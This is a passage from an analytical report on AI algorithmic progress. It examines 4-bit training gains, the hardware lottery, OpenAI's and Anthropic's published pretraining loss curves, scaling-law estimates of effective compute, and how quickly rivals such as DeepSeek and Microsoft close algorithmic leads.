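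The shortfall is larger with 4-bit arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* (November 2026) describes work on the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra system whose peak speed is three times higher in 4-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit. The lab used 4-bit arithmetic only in the forward pass of the model's expert layers. In its largest jobs, pretraining ran 8% faster than with 8-bit arithmetic alone, and reinforcement learning ran 20% faster. By Amdahl's law, making only 11% of the running time three times faster would produce an 8% gain.

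Rounding errors offset part of the gain. The best recipe that Agrusa and colleagues tested left a mixture-of-experts model with a loss about 0.8% higher than 16-bit training. With GPT-3's scaling exponent of 0.048, making up that difference would take about 18% more compute. For a different model, *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that 4-bit training was about 20% faster than 16-bit. If both figures applied to the same run, the speedup would barely make up for the higher loss. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because developers can close much of the gap by switching to higher precision near the end of training. 4-bit training also affects benchmark scores less than loss. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro after 4-bit training, against 62.62% after 8-bit training.

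Blackwell's successor, Rubin, made its first appearance in the MLPerf training benchmark in November 2026, while developers were still making these improvements.

### The hardware lottery

The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades, and they succeeded when graphics chips became programmable.

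The hardware lottery can keep ideas that don't suit existing chips from getting a fair test. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips, which are built mainly for matrix multiplication. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so designers prefer to optimise for models that already have customers. Researchers then choose ideas that run well on those chips, which gives the next designers more reason to favour the same ideas.

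This complicates the claim that a chip's potential is soon used up. Researchers may exhaust the ideas that are easy to run on a chip while hardly exploring others. A slowdown would then show that one family of methods had matured, and there would be little evidence of what the less explored methods could have achieved.

However, the hardware lottery cannot explain the transformer's whole advantage. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of the transformer with the LSTM counts operations, so it leaves out the benefit of running faster on parallel chips. The lottery may still have helped indirectly, because researchers have spent much more time refining transformers than LSTMs.

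### Chau's argument for diminishing returns

When GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model, Brian Chau argued in *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning* that progress in machine learning follows an S-curve and will level off. Much of the early gain came from replacing general-purpose code with kernels written for particular operations, and engineers can remove that inefficiency only once. Nobody has yet written fast kernels for new kinds of operation, so researchers tend to make small changes to existing designs instead.

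Chau expected the cost of hardware to become the next constraint. He cited an estimate that training a conventional model with 10 trillion parameters would cost about $30 billion and occupy a million A100s for over two years. He concluded that AI progress was slowing or about to slow, and put the chance of human-level AI by 2043 at less than 5%.

The point about kernels holds for a fixed operation on a fixed chip, but new chips reopen the gap. FlashAttention, for example, has been rewritten repeatedly for new hardware. The cost estimate was soon out of date, because about 62,000 GB300 chips in 8-bit arithmetic match the peak 16-bit speed of a million A100s, and mixture-of-experts models need far fewer operations than the conventional design behind the estimate. Spending also kept growing, and the general slowdown that Chau expected soon did not come.

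A reader of Brian Chau's forum post replied that none of the sources of growth seemed close to a strong barrier, and that AI programming assistants might speed up work on kernels. AI agents have since begun to speed up that work.

Physical limits may still matter later. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that, depending on the measure, Moore's law has already stalled or will soon meet fundamental limits. Chau argues that most hardware gains for machine learning came from better-organised chips rather than denser transistors, but some of those gains cannot continue for long. Going from 16 bits to 4 made the GB300's peak speed six times higher, and 4 bits can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit.

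### Late discoveries and long-lived chips

Researchers could have found many methods before the machines they used were available. Barnett calculates that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no operations because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently, though testing some of them required many chips. Barnett counts only published experiments, so the true requirements, including failed attempts, were higher.

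Two delays in algorithmic progress are hard to attribute to hardware. FlashAttention came out five years after the transformer, although Nvidia's chips had long had the fast on-chip memory it relies on. OpenAI's 2020 advice on dividing compute between model size and data went uncorrected for two years, although correcting it required more careful experiments rather than a new kind of chip.

Software gains on a chip also continue after its successor arrives. The NanoGPT speedrun, which produced a 35-fold gain on H100s, began in May 2024, two months after Nvidia announced the H100's successor, Blackwell. Most of that gain came from methods that need fewer operations, which would probably have helped on other chips too. But some later work is specific to the old chip. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) uses 4-bit numbers to save memory and reduce traffic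 between chips of the H100's generation, which has no 4-bit arithmetic.

### How well "within years" holds

The claim holds best for gains that depend on a particular chip. Specialists usually need one to three years to use a new number format effectively, and chip generations are about two years apart. The manufacturer can be faster. In Rubin's first MLPerf results, Nvidia (2026) reports 1.4 to 2 times the GB300's performance per chip. Rubin's peak 4-bit training speed is 2.3 times the GB300's, according to Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*, so on some tasks software used much of the improvement from the start.

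Developers explore even these gains within years, but don't use them up that quickly. They were still refining 8-bit training when Blackwell arrived, and 4-bit training when Rubin arrived. Chips seem to be replaced before programmers have finished improving the software for them, so the end of a generation is weak evidence that its software gains had run out.

There is little evidence that methods that reduce the number of operations must be developed within a particular chip's lifetime. Some became practical only when suitable hardware arrived decades later, others could have been developed years earlier, and many also work on the next generation of chips. How quickly they are developed depends more on how many experiments researchers can run and whether anyone thinks of the right one.

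## Do the leading laboratories' training records show diminishing returns?

Public contests and small experiments can't show whether progress is slowing at the companies with the most compute. Two of those companies have published their pretraining losses, OpenAI on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic on 4 December. OpenAI's loss hardly changed for almost three years and then fell steeply, while Anthropic's fell more evenly. Neither pattern looks like steadily diminishing returns, but the companies didn't disclose how much compute each model used, so the records don't show how much of the improvement came from better methods.

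### A plateau, then a steep fall

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. It gives rounded figures for its oldest models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, lists more exact figures for later models.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
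| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

Loss fell by 0.08 in the few months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 still had about the same loss as GPT-4.

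Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, which found the sevenfold acceleration, fitted two connected straight lines to these losses, excluding the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The ratio between these rates is uncertain. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. The first line averages the early drop with the flat years that followed, so it does not show that progress on this measure had nearly stopped.

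Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued. This is right for 2026, but anyone who saw the record as it stood a year earlier could reasonably have concluded that it had.

### Why a scaling law alone predicts slowing

A scaling law predicts smaller and smaller falls in loss when effective compute grows by the same factor each year. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* puts two published laws for general text into the same form. The first comes from OpenAI's work in 2020 and has no floor, while the second comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 and has a floor of 1.69:

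L = 26.4·C^(−0.05)

L = 1.69 + 514.5·C^(−0.156) + 560.2·C^(−0.151)

| Increase in compute (FLOP) | Fall in loss, 2020 law | Fall in loss, 2022 law |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 0.20 | 0.095 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 0.18 | 0.067 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 0.16 | 0.047 |

OpenAI's yearly falls became larger instead, so its effective compute must have started to grow much faster. For a scaling law with floor E and exponent a, the relation is approximately

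yearly fall in loss = a·(L − E)·ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the right exponent or floor for its code, so the next table shows three combinations of the two, using METR's two rates and typical losses of 0.92 before the break and 0.82 after it.

| Assumed floor and exponent | Yearly growth before February 2026 | Yearly growth since |
|---|---|---|
| No floor, 0.048 | 1.6× | 53× |
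| Floor of 0.5, 0.15 | 1.4× | 26× |
| Floor of 0.6, 0.15 | 1.6× | 113× |

The exact numbers mean little because the exponents come from other kinds of text, but the plateau still seems to need more explanation than the fall. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and most estimates put software gains at 3 to 10 times a year, which together would raise effective compute 15- to 50-fold a year. OpenAI's recent pace is near or above the top of that range, but its earlier pace was far below the bottom. The comparison is rough, partly because the higher software estimate includes gains from post-training, which the loss does not measure.

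### Rival explanations

The proposed explanations make different predictions about how much compute the 2026 models used and what should happen next:

| Explanation | Compute per model in 2026 | Next few years |
|---|---|---|
| Several years of research matured together | Rose much less than effective compute | Progress slows once OpenAI has applied the backlog |
| Larger runs on new hardware after a pause | Rose about as much as effective compute | Progress slows once runs make full use of the chips |
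| AI systems improved the designs | Rose much less than effective compute | Progress stays fast or speeds up |
| The measurement changed | No particular pattern | Other test texts show no similar break |

OpenAI favours a mixture of the first two. In a footnote, the company attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI is in the best position to know, but it doesn't give the breakdown that matters here, between research and compute.

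gw, the LessWrong user who blames a failure to scale up pretraining, criticises METR for leaving this ordinary explanation out of its analysis. The public timeline fits it well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five to six months. Outside estimates of the length of a very large training run are three to four months, so there was time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size.

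The fast growth in effective compute that the fitted slopes imply is also more plausible if OpenAI was catching up. But gw's account combines a repair, a backlog of ideas and larger runs, and different mixes of the three could fit many different curves, so it can't show how much each contributed.

OpenAI's data-centre power roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, so a chip shortage probably doesn't fully explain the pause. Much of the new compute may have gone into reinforcement learning. The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that developers were rapidly raising reinforcement learning compute towards the level of pretraining, and that xAI had almost reached it with Grok 4. The post also predicted that new one-gigawatt data centres, including OpenAI's in Abilene, would keep training compute growing through 2026. That timing would fit the explanation based on larger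 runs.

The idea that AI started the acceleration has less support. OpenAI gives automation a minor role, and Anthropic gives a similar account of Claude Mythos Preview, its model of April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as confident that the gains it could identify came from human research. The people involved told the company in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic concedes that it can't substantiate this in public without revealing the research. Some outsiders suspect that larger or better pretraining was also a factor.

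AI may have contributed more to later models. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

### Could the break be an artefact?

A change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can distort a comparison of losses. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and the loss per token rises by about 5% even if the model predicts the code equally well. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then correspond to 0.859 on GPT-4's scale. The switch may therefore have hidden some progress in 2023 and 2024, but it can't explain a steep fall among later models that all used the new tokeniser.

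OpenAI's test set is also small, which adds noise, but much of that noise affects all the models alike because they predict the same code. The test set's narrow content is a more serious problem. A model trained on more code like OpenAI's will predict the test set better without necessarily improving at anything else. OpenAI says that predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what it trained them on.

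Small differences in loss between neighbouring models may also reflect training choices that have little effect on the quality of the finished model. 机器之心 reports a warning from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan that developers can raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Kaplan worries that companies would do this to avoid a limit based on loss, but the same choice could shift a model's loss when no limit exists.

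There may also be fewer independent data points than models. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), suspects that both companies keep training existing base models and release several versions along the way. If so, the falling losses across successive versions could come from one long training run instead of a series of new methods.

None of these problems easily explains a fall from about 0.90 to 0.76. Anthropic's record, which is based on different text, also shows lower losses in 2026, but the acceleration is much less clear.

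### Anthropic's record

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in response to OpenAI's proposal that companies use loss to set common limits on AI development. As Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains, each company uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. 机器之心 lists these figures:

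| Claude model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
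| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Whether the curve turned sharply downwards in 2026, as 机器之心 describes, depends on which models are counted. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell at a rate of about 0.03 a year if Fable 5.2 came out in September, as 机器之心 reports, or about 0.02 if it came out in November, the month of Anthropic's announcement. The pace therefore rose by about half at most. Across the unreleased models, loss fell at a rate of 0.052 a year, but over only three months.

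Putting released and unreleased models on one curve exaggerates the acceleration, because a developer has a model for some time before releasing it. Anthropic's unreleased August model already had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later. METR's fit for OpenAI avoids this problem by leaving out the unreleased model.

Model size also complicates the comparison. The flat stretch from June 2024 to February 2025 consists of three Sonnets, Anthropic's mid-sized line, while Mythos and Fable are its largest models. Part of the drop from 0.279 to 0.250 may therefore reflect a bigger model. If most of that drop came in early 2026, Anthropic's curve fell sharply and then returned to near the usual pace, which would fit a one-off gain better than a lasting acceleration.

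### Frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and in many cases much less. backslashN notes that, according to a later clarification, this figure includes reinforcement learning. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

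Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so fast that they now account for most of the growth in capabilities. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also says that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

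This evidence is important because it comes from people who know the real compute figures. It differs from the "Secret Sauce" study, in which compute was the largest source of progress at the frontier. Both can be right, since that study covered older models and mostly excluded reasoning models.

But the disclosure is an upper limit on most of the models, and it leaves several ways for compute to have mattered:

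- "Most" allows exceptions. Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well, so the strongest models may be the ones above the limit.
- Anthropic gives no figures for earlier models. If a model of 2024 used 10^25 FLOP and its successor used 9 × 10^25, compute still rose ninefold.
- Distillation can keep a model's own total small. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may be partly distilled from a Mythos base model.
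- The total for one run excludes experiments. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it.

Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made Anthropic's pretraining about three times as efficient. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov also guesses, an equally good model would now take about 10^26 FLOP. A threefold gain would be close to the usual yearly estimates, so it wouldn't by itself be evidence of unusual acceleration or diminishing returns.

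### Equal loss, unequal capability

A plateau in loss does not mean a plateau in capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored more than 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with practically the same loss. The gap among OpenAI's models was larger:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and gained 10 points, while o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which made o1 and o3 reasoning models, so part of their gain comes from the extra compute they use when answering.

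The same mismatch between loss and score appears among the 2026 models. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points with a further drop in loss of 0.011. Anthropic's unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the scores are more reliable for comparing models from the same company than models from different companies.

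Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived. Developers also increased reinforcement learning and the compute used for answering in the same few months, so the effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. On that measure, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

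So while OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed flat, its models kept improving through another stage of training. In 2026, pretraining loss fell faster, but METR found no comparable acceleration in capability scores. According to Radar Digital, researchers do not agree on why. One possibility is that the gains from expanding reinforcement learning were temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that if this expansion soon ended, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Faster progress in pretraining may then have offset the shrinking gains from reinforcement learning, leaving the overall pace about the same. Another possibility is that gaining a point on the capability scale has become harder.

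### What would settle the question

The plateau and the fall show that a long flat stretch is poor evidence that ideas have run out. A forecaster who extended OpenAI's curve from 2023 to 2025 would have missed the largest improvement in the record. But the fall is not evidence against diminishing returns on fixed hardware, because OpenAI was adding chips throughout and may have used far more compute on the later models.

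Calculating how much better methods contributed requires each model's pretraining compute, which is missing. If loss follows GPT-3's scaling exponent with no floor, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 34 times as much effective compute. If OpenAI's training compute also rose 34-fold, better methods contributed nothing. If it rose tenfold, the compute-equivalent gain was 3.4, and if it didn't rise at all, the gain was 34. Compute figures would be most useful if each company also said which models continued an earlier run and how much compute went into any larger model that supplied training data.

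To make their losses comparable, companies could report loss per byte, which does not depend on the tokeniser, for code and several other kinds of text. Microsoft has already tested one of its own base models on OpenAI's code, so comparison between companies is practical.

Better still, a company could test the methods directly by training models on the same data with its 2023 recipe and its current one, then publishing both curves. The test would need several levels of compute, because some gains grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies already measure algorithmic progress every few months and asks them to publish the results.

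Even a full set of compute-equivalent gains would show only how fast methods improved. To tell whether returns are diminishing, researchers would also need to know how much effort went into each gain, including staff numbers, experimental compute and help from AI. OpenAI's loss curve, for example, would look the same whether the company kept up a steady pace of software progress with constant research effort or had to double that effort every year.

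## How long does an algorithmic lead last?

A better training method is worth most to a company while its rivals don't have it. Rivals have usually matched a leading model within a few months to about a year, so a single advance rarely gives a company a long lead. But the leader keeps improving during that time, so it can stay ahead for years even if rivals soon match each of its models.

### From a gain to a number of months

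Suppose a leader needs G times less compute than a rival for the same result, and the rival's methods become g times as efficient each year. After t years the rival has gained a factor of g^t, so it reaches the leader's present efficiency when g^t = G. Solving for t gives the length of the lead in years:

t = ln G / ln g

The table gives the length of several leads in months.

| Lead | Rival improves 3× a year | 10× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
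|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 3× | 12 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 10× | 25 | 12 | 10 | 6.7 |

Time grows only with the logarithm of the lead, so a ninefold lead lasts just twice as long as a threefold one.

The formula gives the time until the rival reaches the leader's present level, but the leader may keep improving in the meantime. If the leader's methods improve by a factor of h a year and the rival's by a factor of g, a lead of G becomes G·(h/g)^t after t years. When both improve threefold a year, a threefold lead stays threefold and the rival stays one year behind. If the rival improves fivefold a year and the leader threefold, the rival closes a threefold lead in ln 3/ln(5/3) ≈ 2.2 years.

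A rival can also make up for worse methods by using more compute. Effective compute is G·C, so training with three times as much compute cancels a threefold algorithmic lead, provided the gain is the same at both scales. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, and a rival growing at that pace triples its compute in about eight months. If it also improves its methods threefold a year, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and it reaches the leader's present level in just under five months.

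But the rival needs this extra compute for every run, including its experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Few companies could afford to spend three times that to make up for weaker methods.

### How fast existing capabilities become cheaper

Followers can copy methods and learn from the leader's models, so their g may be higher than the rate at which methods improve at the frontier. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated this catch-up rate for 2023 to 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and set thresholds five points apart. For each threshold, Scher selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model,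 then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

At the median threshold, the compute needed fell 16-fold each year. An average weighted toward the thresholds that Scher judged to have the best data gave a fall of about 60-fold. At these rates, the compute needed halved every two to three months. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks, which implies a fall of roughly 40-fold a year.

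Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the results mainly reflected Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had used a lot of compute to compensate for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and still got a median yearly gain of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. But Shah's broader complaint, that the method is too sensitive to details, is hard to dismiss. The estimated yearly gain ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold depending on the threshold. An early version gave an overall rate of 200-fold because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong. The method always selects the model with the lowest compute figure, so such errors push the estimate up.

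Some of the measured gain also isn't progress over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about a week after Grok 3, passed the same threshold with far less estimated compute, and methods cannot have improved that much in a week. Shah added that developers increasingly train for benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift compute from training to use. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, which is lower than the weighted average, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Shah agreed that the usual threefold estimate is too low for catching up. Scher forecast that the compute needed to reach one DeepSeek model's score would fall about 20-fold in a year, and Shah forecast about 13-fold.

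The cost of running models has fallen more slowly once other causes are removed. In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁·ln(y/(1 − y)) + β₂·t

where y is the score and t the time in years, so that e^(β₂) is the yearly change in price for a fixed score. For open-weight models, and after the adjustment for cheaper hardware, this gave the estimate of about threefold a year. For GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the figure as 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

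The average combines very different rates for different levels of ability. Across all models, and before any adjustment, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The price of a capability seems to fall fastest when the capability is new, which is when a lead in it matters most.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found the same pattern when they tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell 13-fold a year on average, but the annual decline slowed from 75-fold when a model had just reached the score to 4.7-fold two years later. One explanation they suggest is that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium for it.

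| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Fall per year | Months for a threefold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | Use, after adjusting for hardware and competition | 3× | 12 |
| Roodman and Bye | Use, total price | 13× | 5 |
| Scher, median | Training | 16× | 5 |
| Scher, weighted average | Training | 60× | 3 |

The price estimates are weak evidence about rivals. The 13-fold figure includes cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, and a reader of the article pointed out that investors may be subsidising prices. Costs can also fall without a competitor catching up. In Roodman and Bye's main example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in under 18 months, but both the earlier and later models were OpenAI's. Scher's rates are closer to what the formula requires, but they track the most efficient developer at each moment, and a particular rival may be much slower.

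### How rivals catch up

The easiest way to acquire a method is to read about it. Muon spread this way from the NanoGPT speedrun to much larger models, and DeepSeek described its 8-bit training in enough detail for others to use it. METR's estimates of the hours behind the speedrun's records suggest that copying a method also takes less work than inventing one.

Even when a company keeps its methods secret, staff who leave can take their knowledge with them, including knowledge of failed ideas that papers rarely report. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, later founded Inflection AI, and moved to Microsoft in 2024 with much of the Inflection team. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* that this group built Microsoft's first large models partly with techniques from the open-source community.

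Distillation transfers a model's abilities without any knowledge of how its developer trained it. In its fullest form, the student model learns to match the whole set of probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens. If the teacher gives token k a probability of p_k and the student q_k, training minimises

−Σ p_k·ln q_k

A company that shares its model only through a paid service usually doesn't reveal these probabilities. A rival has to train its student on the teacher's written answers, which contain only one token at each step. This still works, because the answers include solutions that the student would otherwise have to learn by trial and error or from human experts.

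A rival that distils a model can match its capability without learning the methods used to train it. The rival still can't train the next model as cheaply as the leader can, so it has to wait for the leader's next model and copy that. Microsoft AI (2026), which trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation, calls distillation a faster way to acquire intelligence but says the result is harder to steer. A leader can also refuse to serve competitors. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

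Rivals may also find the same method themselves. They read the same papers, use similar chips and run into the same bottlenecks, so several teams are often working on an idea when the first team succeeds. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a rival discovered the method independently or learned it from a leak.

Once one group succeeds, others are more likely to succeed too, even if the first group reveals only that it succeeded. Researchers who know that a result is possible can drop other approaches and justify a much larger budget for this one. Even a published loss curve helps a little. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that releasing its models' losses would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

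### DeepSeek and reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and Epoch AI dates the full version to 17 December. OpenAI said that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but it kept the details of the training secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar results in mathematics and programming, and published the main steps of its training. R1 came out a little over four months after the o1 preview and about five weeks after the full version.

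The formula would have predicted a longer delay. By Ho and Berg's estimate, early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain, which should last a year if rivals improve tenfold a year. But that yearly rate is an average over many small improvements, and a rival can copy one large idea all at once. Such formulas therefore work better for a lead made up of many small methods than for one that rests on a single insight.

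OpenAI's lead was longer than the four months between its o1 preview and DeepSeek's release of R1, because OpenAI had the method for some time before the preview. OpenAI also said it had seen signs that DeepSeek distilled its models, which would make R1 partly a copy rather than an independent success. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, V3, so it only had to add the new stage of training. A company without such a model would have taken longer.

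### Microsoft and GPT-5.6

The best public comparison of pretraining comes from Microsoft, which used OpenAI's test set and the same tokeniser. Microsoft's base model, MAI-Base-2, has a loss of 0.819. Microsoft AI head Suleyman says this is in the same range as the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining that base model, Spud, by late March 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*). Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained its model on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September. Microsoft therefore reached Spud's level about six months after OpenAI.

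It apparently did so with less compute. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* quotes Suleyman telling staff that Microsoft had used a quarter as much as OpenAI. Assuming 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, Microsoft's run would have taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Spud at about 2 × 10^26. If the ratio is right, the compute needed to reach this loss fell fourfold in six months, a rate of 16-fold a year. That equals Scher's median, but it is one case and depends on Microsoft's account of its own success.

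The model Microsoft had matched was six months old, and OpenAI had improved on it since. At the pace METR measured for OpenAI in 2026, Microsoft's loss was about four and a half months behind that of GPT-6.2 Astra and seven months behind that of the unreleased November model.

Few other companies could have caught up this way. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports that Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, and Suleyman's comparison drew on technical information about OpenAI's models. But Microsoft started late. Its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and capped its training compute until late 2025, according to Inc. Russia. As recently as June 2026, its reasoning model was only about as good as DeepSeek V3.2, according to The Decoder's *Build 2026*.

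### Open-weight and Chinese models

The record for the most capable AI model has passed from one laboratory to another 12 times since March 2023, about once every three or four months, according to Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch AI's data. Google DeepMind took the record from OpenAI on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later. These changes partly reflect release dates, and the uncertainty ranges of closely ranked models often overlap. The changes show that several companies have similarly capable models, but not that their methods are equally efficient.

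Open-weight models trail closed models by a few months to a year, according to *The Price of Progress*. By November 2025, they offered the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models had the highest scores. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a lag of a year or less even for open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. The size limit makes this a stricter test of efficiency, because a developer can't catch up just by training a bigger model.

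Chinese developers were behind by a similar amount. Epoch AI estimated that their best models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. In January 2025, Dario Amodei judged DeepSeek-V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. At the fourfold yearly progress he assumed, that gap amounts to a 2.2- to 3.2-fold lead.

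But a lag in capability isn't necessarily a lag in methods. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, a seven-month lag equals about a fivefold difference in effective compute. A shortage of chips could explain that whole difference, in which case Chinese methods might be as efficient as American ones.

TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that its model needed 4 to 12 times less pretraining compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro Base for comparable results. DeepSeek would take 7 to 13 months to close a gap of that size if its methods became ten times more compute-efficient each year, and 15 to 27 months if they became three times more efficient each year. However, Microsoft chose the comparison, and it covers only one model from each company.

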